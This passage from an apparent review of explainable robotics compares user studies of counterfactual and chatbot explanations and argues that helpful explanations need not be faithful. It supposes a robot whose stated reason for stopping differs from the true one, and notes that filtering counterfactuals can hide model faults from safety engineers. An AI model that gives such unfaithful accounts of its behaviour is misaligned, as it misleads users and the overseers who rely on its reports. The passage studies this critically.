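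Verbal counterfactuals have a weaker record. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a humanoid robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. It tried to start conversations with whoever seemed most engaged, and 92 visitors took a short test on its tablet. One group read only what the robot had done, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." A second group also read the reason, "because they were looking at me". A third group read the reason and a counterfactual, that the robot would have approached Person B instead if Person A had been looking away. Everyone then predicted what the robot would do if another person were there too.

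People averaged 0.06 points with no reason, 0.23 with a reason and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. Love and colleagues report that the reason helped significantly and that adding the counterfactual removed the benefit. The counterfactual's effect is surprising because the counterfactuals came from the robot's actual decision rule. The extra sentence may have been too much to take in, or may have suggested that the robot really wanted to talk to Person B.

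Both findings need to be replicated. The differences were significant in the paper's regression, but neither would be in a simple comparison of these averages, because individual scores varied so much and each group had about 30 people.

The form of the counterfactual may matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, importance scores for each input, counterfactuals with a single value, and counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model and their demonstrated trust in it, compared with no explanation. The study concerned AI-assisted decisions rather than robots, but the result could apply to the corridor example. If the robot said "I would have driven on had the person been 2 metres or more away" instead of just "2 metres away", people would also know what it would have done at 3 metres.

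A conversation can also make counterfactuals easier to use. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, gave 34 people without technical AI knowledge a chatbot that explained a model's predictions of heart disease risk. Participants had to identify the main reason for a patient's score, find ways to lower the score and work out the effect of a particular change. Between 82% and 94% succeeded, depending on the task. No group used the counterfactuals without the chatbot, so the study can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

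The 14 participants with little or no experience of chatbots scored about 19% lower on these tasks than the other 20, yet trusted the system about as much. Only 29% of the inexperienced users checked its advice against the charts on screen, compared with 65% of the experienced users. Bhattacharya and colleagues see a risk of over-reliance, though they didn't measure it directly. They found no hallucinations in the conversations, so the inexperienced users didn't miss any by not checking.

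Simulator-based explanations have less support from human studies. Gyevnár and colleagues took AXIS's driving scenarios from earlier work in which explanations had helped people, but a language model supplied all the ratings and predictions used to evaluate AXIS's explanations.

### Why a helpful explanation may not be faithful

These studies measure different things, and an unfaithful explanation can do well on any of them.

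| Measure | What the person does | When an unfaithful explanation scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says what the robot will do next | The false reason leads to the same actions as the true one |
| Preference | Chooses the explanation that seems more helpful | It is clear and fits what people expect |
| Trust | Says whether they would rely on the robot | It sounds certain and nothing visible contradicts it |

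Helpfulness ratings measure preference. They depend on the explanation and the reader, so they would stay the same if someone replaced the robot's policy with a different one that produced the same movements. The explanation's faithfulness could change, however, because the explanation might be true of one policy and false of the other.

More trust in a robot is not always better, because people should trust it less when it is about to make a mistake. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people guide a simulated self-driving car using its suggestions. The paper reports how often they complied inappropriately, which is a more useful measure than a trust questionnaire, and separately reports which explanations they preferred.

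Asking people to predict the robot's behaviour comes closest to testing whether its explanations are faithful, provided that they predict what the robot would do rather than what they would do themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tells participants to guess a language model's answer even if they think that answer is wrong. The test cases also have to separate the stated reason from other possible reasons. Suppose the robot stops because a corridor's motion-sensor light is on but explains that it stopped for a person. Anyone who believes the explanation will predict every stop correctly as long as the light works. To expose the error, an experimenter would have to ask what the robot would do if a person were in the corridor and the light were off.

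A more faithful explanation can lead to worse predictions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain an agent that ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route, then predict its next move. Given states and actions, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 5% of cases but predicted the move in 65%, because it had noticed the agent's north-south pattern. Given the tree path, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the move in 40%.

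Making explanations more helpful can also make them less faithful. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend filtering out counterfactuals that contradict common sense. In their example, a model rates an overweight young patient at high risk of diabetes, and the counterfactual is that less exercise would lower the risk. Hiding this from a patient who wants advice is right, but the counterfactual is true of the model and reveals a serious fault in it. A robot with a similar filter might never report that it would have driven on if the person in the corridor had been wearing a dark coat, which a safety engineer would need to know.
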